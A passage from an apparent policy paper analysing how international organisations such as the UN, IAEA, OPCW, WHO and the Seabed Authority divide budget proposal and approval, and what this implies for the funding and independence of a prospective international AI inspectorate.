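This fits the consensus version of the model, but it is weak evidence for proposal power. Under consensus, the total would have stayed at the lowest limit whoever wrote the draft. The limits are known mostly from anonymous sources, and a delegate who claims to have no mandate may be bluffing. The secretariat also could not make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The members had required a zero-growth scenario, so a cheaper budget was available from the start, and they ordered new versions when none of the existing ones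 suited them.

On 7 June 2023 the members asked for a zero real growth version of the budget, and the secretariat supplied one two days later in UNFCCC's *Secretariat response to a request from Parties for information and clarification* (2023). Its figures for the executive office and the main programmes match the adopted 2024–2025 budget to the euro. The members therefore rejected the executive's proposal but adopted another budget written by the executive's own staff.

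The staff's knowledge of costs still gave them some influence. They had put unavoidable cost increases at 19 per cent, and some members asked what these consisted of. UNFCCC's *Secretariat responses to requests from Parties for information and clarification* (2023) lists staff costs, which follow UN salary rules, and non-staff costs. The final increase was also 19 per cent. The members refused to pay for growth, but they seem to have accepted the secretariat's estimate of what maintaining existing work would cost. This is a mild form of Niskanen's information problem, since anyone can look up UN salary scales. An AI inspectorate's estimate of the computing time needed for a new test would be much harder to check.

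The executive secretary's influence shows more clearly in how the money was divided. The proposal for 2026–2027 raised the share of the four main climate programmes and their coordination from 54 to 58 per cent of appropriations and reduced the share for operations. Members cut the proposed total by more than €10 million and the number of posts from 217 to 201, but the programmes kept their 58 per cent in the published decision (UNFCCC, 2025). Because operations shrank, the programmes received slightly more than the whole increase in appropriations. The executive secretary's influence does not explain all of this, however. The secretariat had held briefings and bilateral talks with members before writing the proposal, and the document presents the new balance as a response to their concerns, so the division may have survived partly because the secretariat correctly anticipated what members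 would want.

The executive secretary also kept some power after the vote. The decision allows up to 15 per cent of the total, or nearly €11 million, to be moved between budget lines, as long as no line is cut by more than a quarter. Early in 2026 the executive secretary used this power for what UNFCCC (2026) describes as minor and targeted reallocations.

### Ceilings set before drafting

Large contributors can influence a budget before the executive head drafts it. The Geneva Group, an informal grouping of large and mostly Western contributors to the UN agencies, has coordinated its members' positions on agency budgets since 1964. It has no role under the agencies' treaties and no vote of its own. In the 1980s it pressed for budgets that grew no faster than inflation. If such a group agrees on a ceiling and tells the executive head before drafting begins, the head has to decide whether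 to propose a higher budget despite the group's likely opposition.

In the earlier example, the fallback is $80 million and the decisive member wants $100 million. Without a ceiling, the head could get a majority to approve $120 million. If a group of states owing 60 per cent of the budget announced that it would accept no more than $105 million, the head could still ask the other members to outvote the group. But if the group then paid only its share of $105 million, the body would collect $111 million of its $120 million budget, and if the group paid nothing, the body would collect $48 million. Most heads would therefore propose $105 million, although the ceiling has no legal force.

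A head who drafts to a ceiling cannot set the total but still decides how to spend it. Under zero nominal growth and 3 per cent inflation, the head of the full-sized example body has to save almost $6 million. The head could employ 24 fewer inspectors, employ 24 fewer staff in administration and translation, or cut computing by about 15 per cent, and the draft will contain only the option the head chooses.

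In theory, the power to propose a budget may be very large. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter that makes a series of proposals, with the result of each vote becoming the default for the next. When the policy has many dimensions, as the division of a budget does, the setter in this model gets exactly the outcome it prefers, whatever the original default was.

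In a simple example, the total budget is fixed at $100 million. Three equally large groups of members each care about a single programme, and the head cares only about inspections.

| Millions of dollars | Training | Standards | Research grants | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| After the first vote | 0 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| After the second vote | 5 | 0 | 40 | 55 |
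| After the third vote | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85 |

Two of the three groups gain in each vote, so each proposal passes, yet all three finish far below where they started. These voters are short-sighted, but Ali and colleagues prove their result for voters who look ahead.

Real executives are much weaker than this. The strategy needs majority voting, no amendments from the floor and a head who can keep calling votes. Under consensus, the training group would have blocked it at the first step. Much of a real budget is also committed in advance. In the example body, 60 per cent goes on staff, many of whom the head could not dismiss within a year even with every member's consent. Payers who can cap the total can also cap a programme, just by telling the head that they would find a larger inspection budget hard to support.

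Such private messages are a particular problem for an inspectorate. If the members cut $10 million from a draft budget in open session, everyone can see who asked for the cut and whether it came soon after a harsh report. If the head leaves out the $10 million because a large contributor privately mentioned a lower ceiling, there is no proposal to reject and no vote on the cut to record. The draft may then pass unanimously and look like proof of the members' support.

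The climate secretariat's budget scenarios suggest a partial remedy. Because the members require an estimate of actual needs, anyone can see that they adopted €81.5 million against a stated need of €109.8 million. The documents also list much of the work that would lose its regular funding. An AI body's treaty could require the same estimate every year, along with a published record of any ceiling a member had given the head. The estimate would need an outside check, since an agency that estimates its own needs has a reason to overstate them. Payers could still convey a ceiling without writing it down, but the head would have to publish a figure for the inspections the body needed and then explain why the draft budget paid for fewer.

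## How five international organisations divide proposal and approval

In the United Nations, the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Seabed Authority, the executive head drafts the budget and the member states approve it. All five require a two-thirds majority if the final decision comes to a vote. They differ in who can amend the draft before that vote and in whether the full membership can amend it. In the agenda-setter model, the head's power depends on these amendment rules.

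The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and the OPCW inspects chemical ones. The Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. In the table, "plenary" means the full assembly of member states.

| | UN | IAEA | OPCW | WHO | Seabed Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Secretary-General | Director General, on the Board's behalf | Director-General | Director-General | Secretary-General |
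| Who reviews | Advisory committee of 21 individuals, then a committee of all members | Budget committee and working group, then a Board of 35 states | Executive Council of 41 states | A committee of the Executive Board, then the full Board of 34 | Finance Committee of 15, then a Council of 36 states |
| Can the council change the draft? | No council takes part | Yes, the Board submits its own estimates | Yes in practice, by negotiating a revised draft | No, it forwards the draft with recommendations | Only on the basis of the Finance Committee's advice |
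| Can the plenary amend? | Yes | No, it approves or returns | Yes, the treaty sets no limit | Yes | No, it returns what it does not accept |
| Majority needed | Two thirds of those voting | Two thirds of those voting, in Board and plenary | Two thirds of all Council members, then two thirds of those voting in the plenary | Two thirds of those voting in the plenary | Consensus in the Finance Committee; two thirds in Council and plenary if consensus fails there |
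| What consensus adds | Members try to avoid outvoting large payers | Governments settle the figures before the Board meets | The chair must delay a vote by 24 hours to seek agreement | Members usually adopt the budget without a vote | Consensus is the written rule, and one committee member can block |

### The UN's advisory committee

Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly considers and approves the UN's regular budget. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, and the Security Council has no part in the process.

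The United Nations' *Financial Regulations and Rules* (2018) let the Secretary-General decide the content of the programmes in the draft budget and how much money to propose for each. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, no committee may recommend a resolution that costs money without an estimate from the Secretary-General. Delegates who want a new activity must therefore rely on the secretariat's staff to estimate its cost, which gives the staff the kind of information advantage that Niskanen described.

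The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) stands between the Secretary-General and the Assembly. The Assembly created it in February 1946 with nine members and has enlarged it four times since. According to the United Nations' *About the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ)*, its 21 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They have three-year terms, may stand again, and must all have different nationalities. At least three must be financial experts of recognised standing.

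ACABQ sees the budget before most delegates do. The financial regulations of the United Nations (2013) require the Secretary-General to send it the draft at least 12 weeks before the Assembly's session opens. Member states must receive the draft at least five weeks before the session, together with ACABQ's report critiquing it. These deadlines date from when the UN budgeted every two years. It now budgets every year.

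ACABQ can only advise on the draft, but it meets for 44 weeks a year. The Assembly's budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has delegates from every member state. When the Fifth Committee runs short of time, a delegate who wants savings can support a cut that ACABQ has already recommended and justified. The Assembly has also delegated one kind of decision to ACABQ, whose consent the Secretary-General needs for some transfers between budget lines during the year.

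Late changes to a budget probably make delegates more dependent on this advice. In 2025 the Secretary-General revised the 2026 estimates as part of the UN80 reform programme. The United Nations' *About the ACABQ* lists a session on the revised estimates that began on 8 September and ended on 19 December, less than two weeks before the budget year started.

ACABQ is more independent of governments than a committee of delegates would be, but not fully independent. Its members need the Assembly's votes to win a second term, and some may hope for a post in their own foreign ministry afterwards. Large contributors have no reserved seats. The Western European and other States group, which includes the United States for elections, has four of the 21 seats (19 per cent), while the United States alone owes 22 per cent of the regular budget.

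Large contributors have more power in practice than these rules give them. UN members normally try to agree on the budget without a vote, a practice that the United States strengthened by withholding funds in 1986. ACABQ's recommended cuts give members a convenient basis for compromise.

An AI inspectorate could copy the committee, but financial experts would help only a little with its largest uncertainties. They could spot an inflated travel budget, but they might not know whether a new test needs $5 million of computing or $15 million. The committee would need members who had run such tests. Many people with that experience work for the companies under inspection, so the inspectorate would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

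The UN's procedure would apply to an AI body only if states founded it as part of the UN. Under the Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's own budget but can only make recommendations on the administrative budgets of specialised agencies such as WHO. States that founded an AI body by separate treaty could therefore choose a different procedure.

### The IAEA's Board and its estimates

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors, a group of member states, proposes the budget by submitting annual estimates to the General Conference. The Director General "initially" prepares the estimates to make the Board's work easier, and works under the Board's authority and control. The Board can therefore replace the Director General's figures with its own before the full membership votes.

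The Conference may approve the Board's estimates or return them, in whole or in part, with recommendations. If it returns them, the Board submits further estimates for approval. The Conference cannot set its own figure, however large the majority in favour. The Statute does not limit how many times the Conference can return the estimates, and it provides no fallback budget in the meantime.

Suppose the example body, with 100 members, used these rules, and its executive head asked for $220 million for the coming year. The Board cuts this to $200 million. If 70 members of the plenary want the full $220 million, they have more than two thirds of the votes but still cannot adopt it. They can return the estimates and recommend more money, and the Board can reply with $202 million. As the new year approaches, most of them will prefer to accept $202 million, so that salaries are paid in January,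 than to return the estimates again. The Board resembles Romer and Rosenthal's setter but has less power, because the plenary can send a proposal back without the rejection being final.

The same limit can also protect inspections. If a majority in the plenary wanted to move $20 million from inspections to training courses, which many members would find more useful at home, it could not do so by amendment. It would have to persuade the Board, where a two-thirds majority must support the total. Whether the limit helps or harms an inspectorate depends on which organ is more hostile to its work.

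The outgoing Board designates to seats the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any listed region that has none of the ten. The Conference elects another 22 members for two-year terms. Neither route depends on financial contributions, although many of the most advanced states are also large contributors.

Most of the bargaining takes place before the Board votes. According to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023), the secretariat takes informal guidance from members while drafting the budget. The Director General sends out the draft in the first quarter of the year before a two-year budget begins. A working group then negotiates under two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Board's budget committee meets in early May to agree on the figures, the Board makes its recommendation in June,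 and the Conference decides in September.

The hardest part is usually balancing what members call promotional work, such as technical cooperation and nuclear energy, against non-promotional work, such as safeguards and security. Safeguards, the inspections and other checks that keep nuclear material out of weapons, accounted for 39 per cent of the regular budget requested for 2024–2025. States that mainly want technical help can refuse to agree to more money for inspectors until they get something in return, even if they have no complaint about the inspectors.

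By the time the Conference meets in September, there is often little left to decide. In the resolution in the IAEA's *Regular Budget Appropriations for 2024* (2023), the Conference accepted the Board's recommendations and appropriated €430 million for operations. The Conference may still have some influence, since governments outside the Board can make their views known during the spring, but they have to do so before it meets.

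The Director General's request for 2023 shows that the right to draft a budget can give little control over its size. Members had already approved a 1.7 per cent increase when inflation rose sharply. The Director General then asked for a total increase of 11.6 per cent, which according to Mayhew and Kirsten was only enough to maintain the budget's purchasing power. A special session of the Conference approved 6.6 per cent. If the inflation estimate was right, this left the budget about 4.5 per cent too small to pay for the same work.

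### Councils that revise and councils that forward

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's draft programme and budget also goes through a council. The Executive Council considers the draft and submits it to the Conference of the States Parties, which considers and adopts it. The Convention has no equivalent of the IAEA's ban on amendments in the plenary. But the Council's threshold is harder to reach than the IAEA Board's, because it requires two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, rather than two thirds of those voting. A member government can therefore help to block a budget by abstaining or staying away.

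Members of the Conference must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking agreement. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A reluctant state therefore gets one more day to bargain but cannot veto the decision. The lack of a veto mattered in 2018, when members voted on the budget after a dispute over identifying the users of chemical weapons.

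The Council usually gets a draft that the Director-General has already discussed with governments. For the 2025 budget, the OPCW (2024) issued the Director-General's proposal in July, planned meetings with members for September, and scheduled the Council for October and the Conference for November. The proposal revised figures that the Conference had already adopted for 2024 and 2025 together. The OPCW budgets for two years at a time, but its financial rules require a review of the second year, so both the Director-General and the members get another chance to change that year's budget.

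In that review the Director-General left the ordinary programmes at €82.1 million and asked for another €5.4 million, mostly for building security and equipment, to be funded from a surplus rather than higher contributions. The Director-General also asked members to accept higher grades for three posts in the finance branch. These would cost €64,400, less than a tenth of one per cent of the proposed budget, and the secretariat would offset them by spending less on insurance. The Director-General had the right to propose a budget, but having to explain even three promotions to 41 governments left little freedom to manage.

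The OPCW's budget makes it hard to cut inspections unnoticed, because the treaty requires separate chapters for verification costs and for administrative and other costs. If members moved money from inspectors to conferences, the chapter totals would change. In the revised 2025 budget, verification and inspections together received €33.9 million, or 41 per cent of the ordinary programmes. An AI treaty could require the same division at almost no cost.

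WHO's Executive Board has less formal control over the draft budget than the councils of the IAEA and the OPCW. Under Article 55 of the WHO Constitution, the Director-General prepares the budget estimates, and the Board submits "such budget estimates" to the World Health Assembly with any recommendations it thinks advisable. This wording means the Board must pass on the Director-General's estimates even if it recommends a lower total. The Assembly then reviews and approves the budget, and its procedural rules require a two-thirds vote to set the amount.

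A Director-General who knows that the Board objects will usually revise the draft, because many of the same governments will vote on it in the Assembly, but the decision to revise is the Director-General's. Under the IAEA rule, but not the WHO rule, a board could hide a request for more inspectors from the full membership.

Approval also works differently at WHO, where the Assembly approves a spending plan that assessed contributions only partly fund. After the vote, the Director-General may still have to find donors for much of the budget.

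### The Seabed Authority's Finance Committee

Large contributors have their strongest formal position at the Seabed Authority. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) created a 15-member Finance Committee and reserved seats on it for the five largest contributors to the administrative budget. The seats stay reserved until the Authority can cover its administrative expenses from other income, such as payments from mining. The committee decides questions of substance by consensus, so any member, including each of the five largest contributors, can block a recommendation.

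Under the agreement, any decision of the Council or the Assembly with budgetary implications "shall be based on" the advisory committee's recommendations, so a veto in the committee matters. Another clause requires the two organs only to take those recommendations into account. A determined majority might use this weaker wording to justify a different budget, but it would first have to get around the stronger clause.

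The Council's voting rules add further vetoes. The Council seeks consensus, and if that fails, it needs a two-thirds majority that no chamber opposes. Chambers are groups of Council members with a shared economic position, and one consists of four of the states that have invested most in seabed mining. Any three of those four can therefore block a budget that every other Council member supports. The Assembly must also base its budget decision on the Council's recommendation and send back anything it does not accept. The investing states thus have a say over the income of the organisation that regulates their own mining ventures. States with large AI laboratories might well want a similar say over a body that regulates those laboratories.

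The 2026 budget round shows how much the Finance Committee can change. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the Secretary-General proposed $37.9 million for 2027 and 2028. The committee left $0.9 million for a planned economic commission to a separate decision. It considered the other $36.9 million from 8 to 10 July, asked the Secretary-General for a revised proposal, and then recommended $30.7 million, a cut of 17 per cent. The Council passed on the committee's figures unchanged on 24 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026), and the Assembly approved them five days later.

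The Secretary-General still got a larger approved budget, averaging $15.4 million a year compared with $13.1 million for 2025. Excluding the economic commission, members granted about 42 per cent of the increase over 2025 proposed in the original draft. The climate secretariat received a similar share of its proposed increase for 2026–2027, but two small budgets are not enough evidence that this is typical.

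In the Assembly's decision, the International Seabed Authority (2026) describes the budget "as proposed by the Secretary-General and revised by the Finance Committee". Readers can compare the documents to find the size of the cut, but not who demanded it, because the committee's report gives only its collective view. The large contributors' reserved seats do not prove that they were responsible, since any committee member from another state could also have insisted on a lower figure.

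The committee also had ordinary reasons for caution. The secretariat had left about $705,000 of its 2025 programme money unspent and had not held the usual online exchanges before the meeting. The committee expressed "grave concern" about some of the secretariat's answers and found that the secretariat seemed to have changed the grading of posts without the Assembly's permission. None of this suggests that members were punishing the Authority for a regulatory decision.

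The Assembly responded by tightening its control over staff. It asked the Secretary-General not to create, abolish or convert any post, even temporarily, without its prior approval. The Secretary-General may still move up to 15 per cent of each budget section, but the committee had heard concerns that the secretariat had sometimes exceeded this limit. If a company released an unexpected model, the head of an AI inspectorate with similar rules might have to wait for the plenary, possibly for a year, before turning a vacant translator's post into an inspector's post.

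The Finance Committee and ACABQ get their influence in different ways. ACABQ works for most of the year but can only advise. The Finance Committee held eight formal meetings in four days and complained that meeting once a year was not enough. It may know much less about the secretariat's costs than ACABQ knows about the UN's, but it can withhold the recommendation that the other organs need.

### How many states could stop an increase

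The same disagreement could end differently under each of these procedures. Suppose again that the example body has 100 members and its head asks for $220 million, up from $200 million last year. Five states that together owe 60 per cent of the budget oppose any increase, since they would pay $12 million of it. Assume that everybody votes, that each council has as many seats as the real one, and that all five states have seats on it.

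Under the UN's or WHO's written rules, 34 votes against would stop the increase in the plenary, so the five states would need 29 allies. Under the IAEA's rules, 12 votes against would be enough in the 35-member Board, so they would need seven. In a council like the OPCW's, they would need nine other members to vote no, abstain or stay away. Under the Seabed Authority's rules, they would need no allies, because one of them alone could withhold consent in the Finance Committee.

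These figures measure only formal power. At the UN, the five states could also threaten to pay late. At the Seabed Authority, a state that repeatedly blocked the budget would annoy governments whose support it needed on mining rules. The figures also apply only when the large payers agree with one another, which is unlikely if they include both the United States and China.

Of the five organisations, WHO gives its executive the most formal power over the proposal, because the Director-General's estimates must reach the plenary even if the Board dislikes them. The UN Secretary-General has nearly as much, since his proposal also goes to the whole membership, but ACABQ's criticism accompanies it. Neither executive can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because both plenaries can amend the proposal. The Seabed Authority gives large contributors the most power, with guaranteed seats and a veto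 while the budget is taking shape.

The IAEA's rules favour the states on its Board, and the drafters of an AI treaty that copied them would have to define "most advanced". If they reserved Board seats for the ten members most advanced in AI, the states with the leading laboratories would help to decide each year how much the inspectors of those laboratories could spend. Those states might refuse to join without such seats. The drafters could still let the executive head's original estimates go to the plenary alongside the Board's version, as WHO does, so that all members could see what the Board had removed.

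## Whether separating proposal from approval protects independence

People disagree about whether having the executive propose the budget and members approve it protects or weakens the staff's independence, partly because they compare this arrangement with different alternatives. An inspectorate may well be more independent when its head drafts the budget than when governments write and adopt it alone. It may be more independent still if it has an income that governments cannot control.

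### Reasons to expect protection

The argument that separation protects independence begins with the executive head's knowledge of the work. The head can see which laboratories the inspectors have not visited, how long a test takes and what it costs, so the head's draft should match the work better than one written by diplomats. But members who expect a padded draft will cut an accurate one too. Suppose the example body needs $40 million for 100 inspections, and members cut every request by a fifth. An honest head gets $32 million, enough for 80 inspections. The next head asks for $50 million to get $40 million, and from then on the draft is a poor guide to need. Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* shows that an agency that wants the largest possible budget does not necessarily produce too much once the legislature can bargain with it. Bargaining therefore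 makes padding less dangerous, but it gives members no more reason to believe the agency's figures.

Supporters also argue that publishing the draft budget makes political cuts visible, unless a government has privately told the head beforehand to stay under a lower limit. But publicity deters only governments that would be embarrassed by it, and one that openly calls the inspectors illegitimate may be glad to have its vote recorded.

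Finally, members that have approved a budget have a reason to pay for it. A foreign ministry that voted for $200 million can hardly tell its finance ministry that the bill is unfair. But the governments most likely to withhold money are those that were outvoted. Even when a government votes yes, its vote doesn't bind its parliament, which in many countries has to release the money separately.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

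Critics reply that regular approval gives members repeated chances to punish the body for its findings. But members vote on the budget collectively, so a criticised state would need support from others, who may have liked the report. The state could probably do more harm on its own by paying its contribution late.

More worryingly, the head may expect punishment and soften the report in advance. Suppose the head sees a 20 per cent chance that a blunt report will lead to a cut of $20 million. The expected loss is $4 million, the cost of ten inspections, and a milder summary would avoid it. Even a head who cared only about inspections might then choose the milder summary. The main argument against softening is that members who discover it will trust later reports less and may see little point in paying for them. Whether a head fears a budget cut more than discovery probably depends on the person.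 Outsiders can seldom check whether a report was softened, since they would have to compare the inspectors' drafts with what the body published.

Where budgets require consensus, as in the climate convention, every contributor has a veto. This is the critics' last argument against separating proposal from approval, but it is an objection to the voting rule, because states can separate the two and still decide by majority.

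### When two budget-makers discipline each other

The economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) study a similar question about governments and voters in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They argue that dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps stop politicians from abusing their office if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy needs the consent of both. They assume that no constitution can provide for every abuse and that elections alone do not deter it all.

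A simplified example shows why. Suppose a single ruler could divert $50 million this year and then lose the next election, while staying in office is worth $30 million. To prevent this, voters have to tolerate the diversion of $20 million, so that the ruler does as well by taking that amount and staying in office as by taking the full $50 million. Now suppose a legislature sets the total budget and an executive divides it, and both must agree. If the executive would keep almost all of any excess, the legislature gains little by allowing one and risks losing office, which is worth $30 million to it. It therefore holds the total down, and voters lose much less.

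In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn that separating powers can harm voters if it creates a common-pool problem, in which each body draws on the same money without bearing the full cost. If the executive and the legislature can each spend without the other's consent, each has a reason to take money that the other would otherwise take.

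The common-pool warning applies quite well to international bodies. A member with a 0.01 per cent share pays only $2,000 towards a $20 million training programme, so it has little reason to ask whether the programme is worth the money. An executive head who drafts one coherent budget can resist some of the demands for such programmes, as long as delegates cannot add programmes freely.

The reassuring half of the result applies less well to an inspectorate. It depends on voters being able to remove both the executive and the legislature. An inspectorate's members can dismiss its head, but if a state is trying to suppress a finding, only its own government can dismiss its delegates. The model also concerns politicians who take too much for themselves, whereas the fear with an inspectorate is that staff will underreport.

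The head who proposes the budget and the delegates who approve it may also lack opposing interests. A head who hopes for reappointment depends on those same delegates, so the two sides can quietly agree on an undemanding programme. The OPCW's Director-General, for instance, serves four years and may be renewed once. A single longer term would remove this reason to please delegates, though the head might still hope for a later job at home.

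Another difference is that both bodies in the model want to reach agreement, whereas a state that wants the inspectorate closed may prefer deadlock. The theory therefore supports requiring both sides to consent to spending, but it gives little reason to think that this alone would protect an unwelcome report.

### The dispute over attributing chemical attacks

The OPCW provides the clearest practical test. In June 2018, its members gave its staff the new task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia, Syria's ally, had already vetoed the renewal of an earlier joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW (Sanders-Zakre 2019, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). After losing the June vote, Russia contested the funding.

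Georgy Kalamanov, Russia's deputy minister of industry and trade, set out Russia's case in *Statement by Georgy Kalamanov* (2018). The secretariat's first draft budget for 2019, presented on 6 July, kept to zero nominal growth and had no extra money for attribution. Kalamanov said a later draft added €2.4 million for it. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018), the British government described a 2.4 per cent increase, covering part of the attribution work and cyber-security. On a budget of roughly €70 million, that would be about €1.7 million, so the two governments were probably counting different things.

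The Executive Council met twice without reaching consensus, and the draft went to the full Conference. Russia and Iran proposed three amendments to restore zero nominal growth. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Third Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2018), the most successful amendment got 29 votes, with 85 against. The Conference then adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27. Viet Nam News' *Russia warns of split in chemical arms body* reported that this was the OPCW's first vote on a budget. Budget votes followed in each of the next three years.

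| Date of vote | Budget | For | Against | Abstained | In favour, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2018 | 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% |
| 28 November 2019 | 2020 | 106 | 19 | 17 | 85% |
| 1 December 2020 | 2021 | 103 | 14 | 13 | 88% |
| 1 December 2021 | 2022–2023 | 102 | 12 | 18 | 89% |

The budget needed two thirds of the votes cast. Even if every abstaining state had voted against it in 2018, it would have passed with three votes to spare.

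Separating proposal from approval helped expose the attempted cut. Because the attribution money was in the draft, its opponents had to propose amendments, and the report lists how each state voted. It also helped that the money was part of the whole budget. The Indian Embassy in the Netherlands (2018) explained that India objected to the attribution mechanism but abstained because it supported the OPCW's other work. India might have voted against the attribution team in a separate vote.

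Kalamanov objected to this feature because states that rejected the team on principle still had to pay for it. He also criticised the plan to cover field missions and expert advice with about €1.3 million in voluntary contributions. He argued that donors would then decide whether the team went to the site of an alleged attack and would influence how it handled evidence. Russia had an obvious interest in discrediting the team and wanted to remove its regular-budget funding. But his argument about donors is sound, and it is a reason to fund all of a contested investigation from the regular budget.

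The 6 July draft seems to count against the claim that an executive will ask for what the work needs, because it left out the cost of the attribution work that the members had ordered nine days earlier. Fear of the coming dispute could explain the omission, but so could the lack of time. The secretariat does not seem to have been timid, since it later requested the money and advertised posts in the attribution team before the Conference had approved them, a step Kalamanov considered improper.

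Fear of the annual budget vote clearly did not stop the team from publishing either. It issued its second report, on an attack in the Syrian town of Saraqib, on 12 April 2021. Nine days later the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (OPCW 2021), to suspend some of Syria's rights as a member over its possession and use of chemical weapons. The next budget still passed easily that December. At the same session, Russia sought a separate vote on passages of the annual report, which The Trench's *OPCW* describes as an attempt to remove mentions of the team's activities. Russia lost by 76 votes to 15 (OPCW 2021). The team's reports were blunt, but that does not prove that nobody softened them.

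Majority voting made the attribution money possible, since a consensus rule would have required Russia's agreement. In 2019, Russia and its allies were trying to block any budget that included the attribution team, which could have left the whole agency unable to operate, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*. The compulsory 24-hour delay brought no progress, CBW Events reported, and members then decided by majority vote.

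Approving a budget by vote did not make the outvoted states willing to pay. In 2018 Russia said that it might withhold part of its regular contribution because the Conference was keeping an unspent surplus from 2016 instead of crediting members with their shares. Repeated votes also caused diplomatic friction. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has complained that the OPCW now calls votes by default and is losing its tradition of consensus. States that oppose a body's findings have an interest in making such complaints, but members that are outvoted every year may also become less willing to admit its inspectors.

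By 2025 the dispute over the budget had eased. That year's draft budget gave the attribution team seven of the 471 fixed-term posts, within the ordinary verification programme. The Conference adopted the 2026–2027 budget without a vote on 25 November 2025, though Russia dissociated itself from the consensus. Russia also failed to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

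### Nuclear safeguards and evidence from Syria

A different danger is that an agency can have the right to draft its budget and still receive too little money, as the IAEA did for safeguards. From the mid-1980s, its members held the regular budget to roughly zero real growth while the work expanded. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency developed stronger inspections, and the break-up of the Soviet Union brought more states and sites under safeguards. Successive Directors General could point to the need when they drafted the budget, but the regular budget still fell short. The agency covered part of the gap with voluntary contributions, especially from the United States.

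The freeze ended in July 2003, when the Board agreed by consensus to raise the regular budget by about $25 million, or roughly a tenth, in stages from 2004 to 2007. The largest part went to safeguards. Over the previous year, evidence of undeclared nuclear work had emerged in Iran, and North Korea had expelled inspectors. These events probably did more than any draft budget to persuade governments.

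The timing is also evidence that the United States did not simply use the budget to punish the agency. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei undercut an American claim by telling the UN Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Four months later, the United States supported the larger budget. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but dropped its opposition in 2005. A government that values inspections may prefer to replace the agency's head rather than damage the agency, so protecting the budget alone would not protect the head from removal.

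The UN's mechanism on crimes in Syria tested whether a majority could move a contested investigation onto secure funding. The General Assembly created it on 21 December 2016 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. It collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes and prepares case files for courts, but cannot prosecute anyone. The UN estimated that the mechanism would need about $13 million for its first year, all from voluntary contributions. Its staff therefore had to look for donors while still setting up the investigation.

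A year later, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to include the mechanism in a future regular budget, using the members' authority to tell the executive what to propose. The money first appeared in the $3.07 billion budget for 2020, which the Assembly adopted on 27 December 2019 after defeating Russian attempts to remove the mechanism's funding. Russia responded that it would reconsider its future payments. As at the OPCW, majority approval protected an investigation from a powerful opponent but did not make that opponent willing to pay.

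None of these disputes shows what happens when the largest payers want an investigation to fail. The United States, with a share of about 22 per cent, backed the OPCW team, the Syria mechanism and the 2003 safeguards increase. Under the UN scale for 2019–2021, Russia owed about 2.4 per cent and China about 12 per cent. Most of the leading developers subject to an AI inspectorate would be in the United States and China, which together owe 42 per cent under the current UN scale. Even if they lost a budget vote by a wide margin, they could leave the example body $84 million short by withholding their contributions.

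### Other ways to set the budget

A council of member states could both draft and adopt the budget. Its members would know what their finance ministries would accept, so they could decide quickly and might pay more reliably. But nobody outside the council would see an independent estimate of need. If the council provided $30 million for inspections, member states outside it could not tell whether the inspectors had asked for $31 million or $60 million. Having the head of the body publish an estimate would solve much of this problem, but it would also restore part of the separation between proposal and approval.

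At the other extreme, many central banks set their own budgets. The board of the US Federal Reserve charges its costs to the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which earn most of their income from interest on securities. Congress does not vote on the board's yearly spending, so politicians cannot threaten to cut next year's staff if they dislike an interest-rate decision. An inspectorate has no comparable source of income. To produce $200 million a year at a real return of 3 per cent, the example body would need an endowment of about $6.7 billion, or 33 years of contributions paid in advance.

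Self-financing also gives whoever runs the agency a great deal of power. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve at its director's request, up to a legal limit. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted a much smaller bureau, requested nothing for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the limit by nearly half. If a hostile government could place an ally at the head of a self-financing inspectorate, it would not need to win a budget vote to reduce the inspectorate's funding. When members must approve the budget that the head proposes, they can at least object if the head asks for too little.

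A multi-year formula is more practical. The head could propose a five-year budget that starts at $200 million and rises with inflation, and the members could approve it. At 3 per cent inflation, the budget would reach about $225 million in the fifth year. Members angered by a report in the second year would have to wait until the renewal to cut the budget, and other issues might matter more by then. The members should settle the renewal at least a year before the formula expires, or the staff may become cautious in the final months.

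The formula would also have to follow the workload. It could add $1 million for every developer above the 45 assumed at the start, so 60 developers would add $15 million. States would then argue over who counts as a developer, but they could settle this before anyone knew what the next inspection would find. Computing costs are harder to predict. A new kind of test might double them within a year, so members would need a way to add money between renewals. If they could also use it to remove money, the yearly threat of cuts would return.

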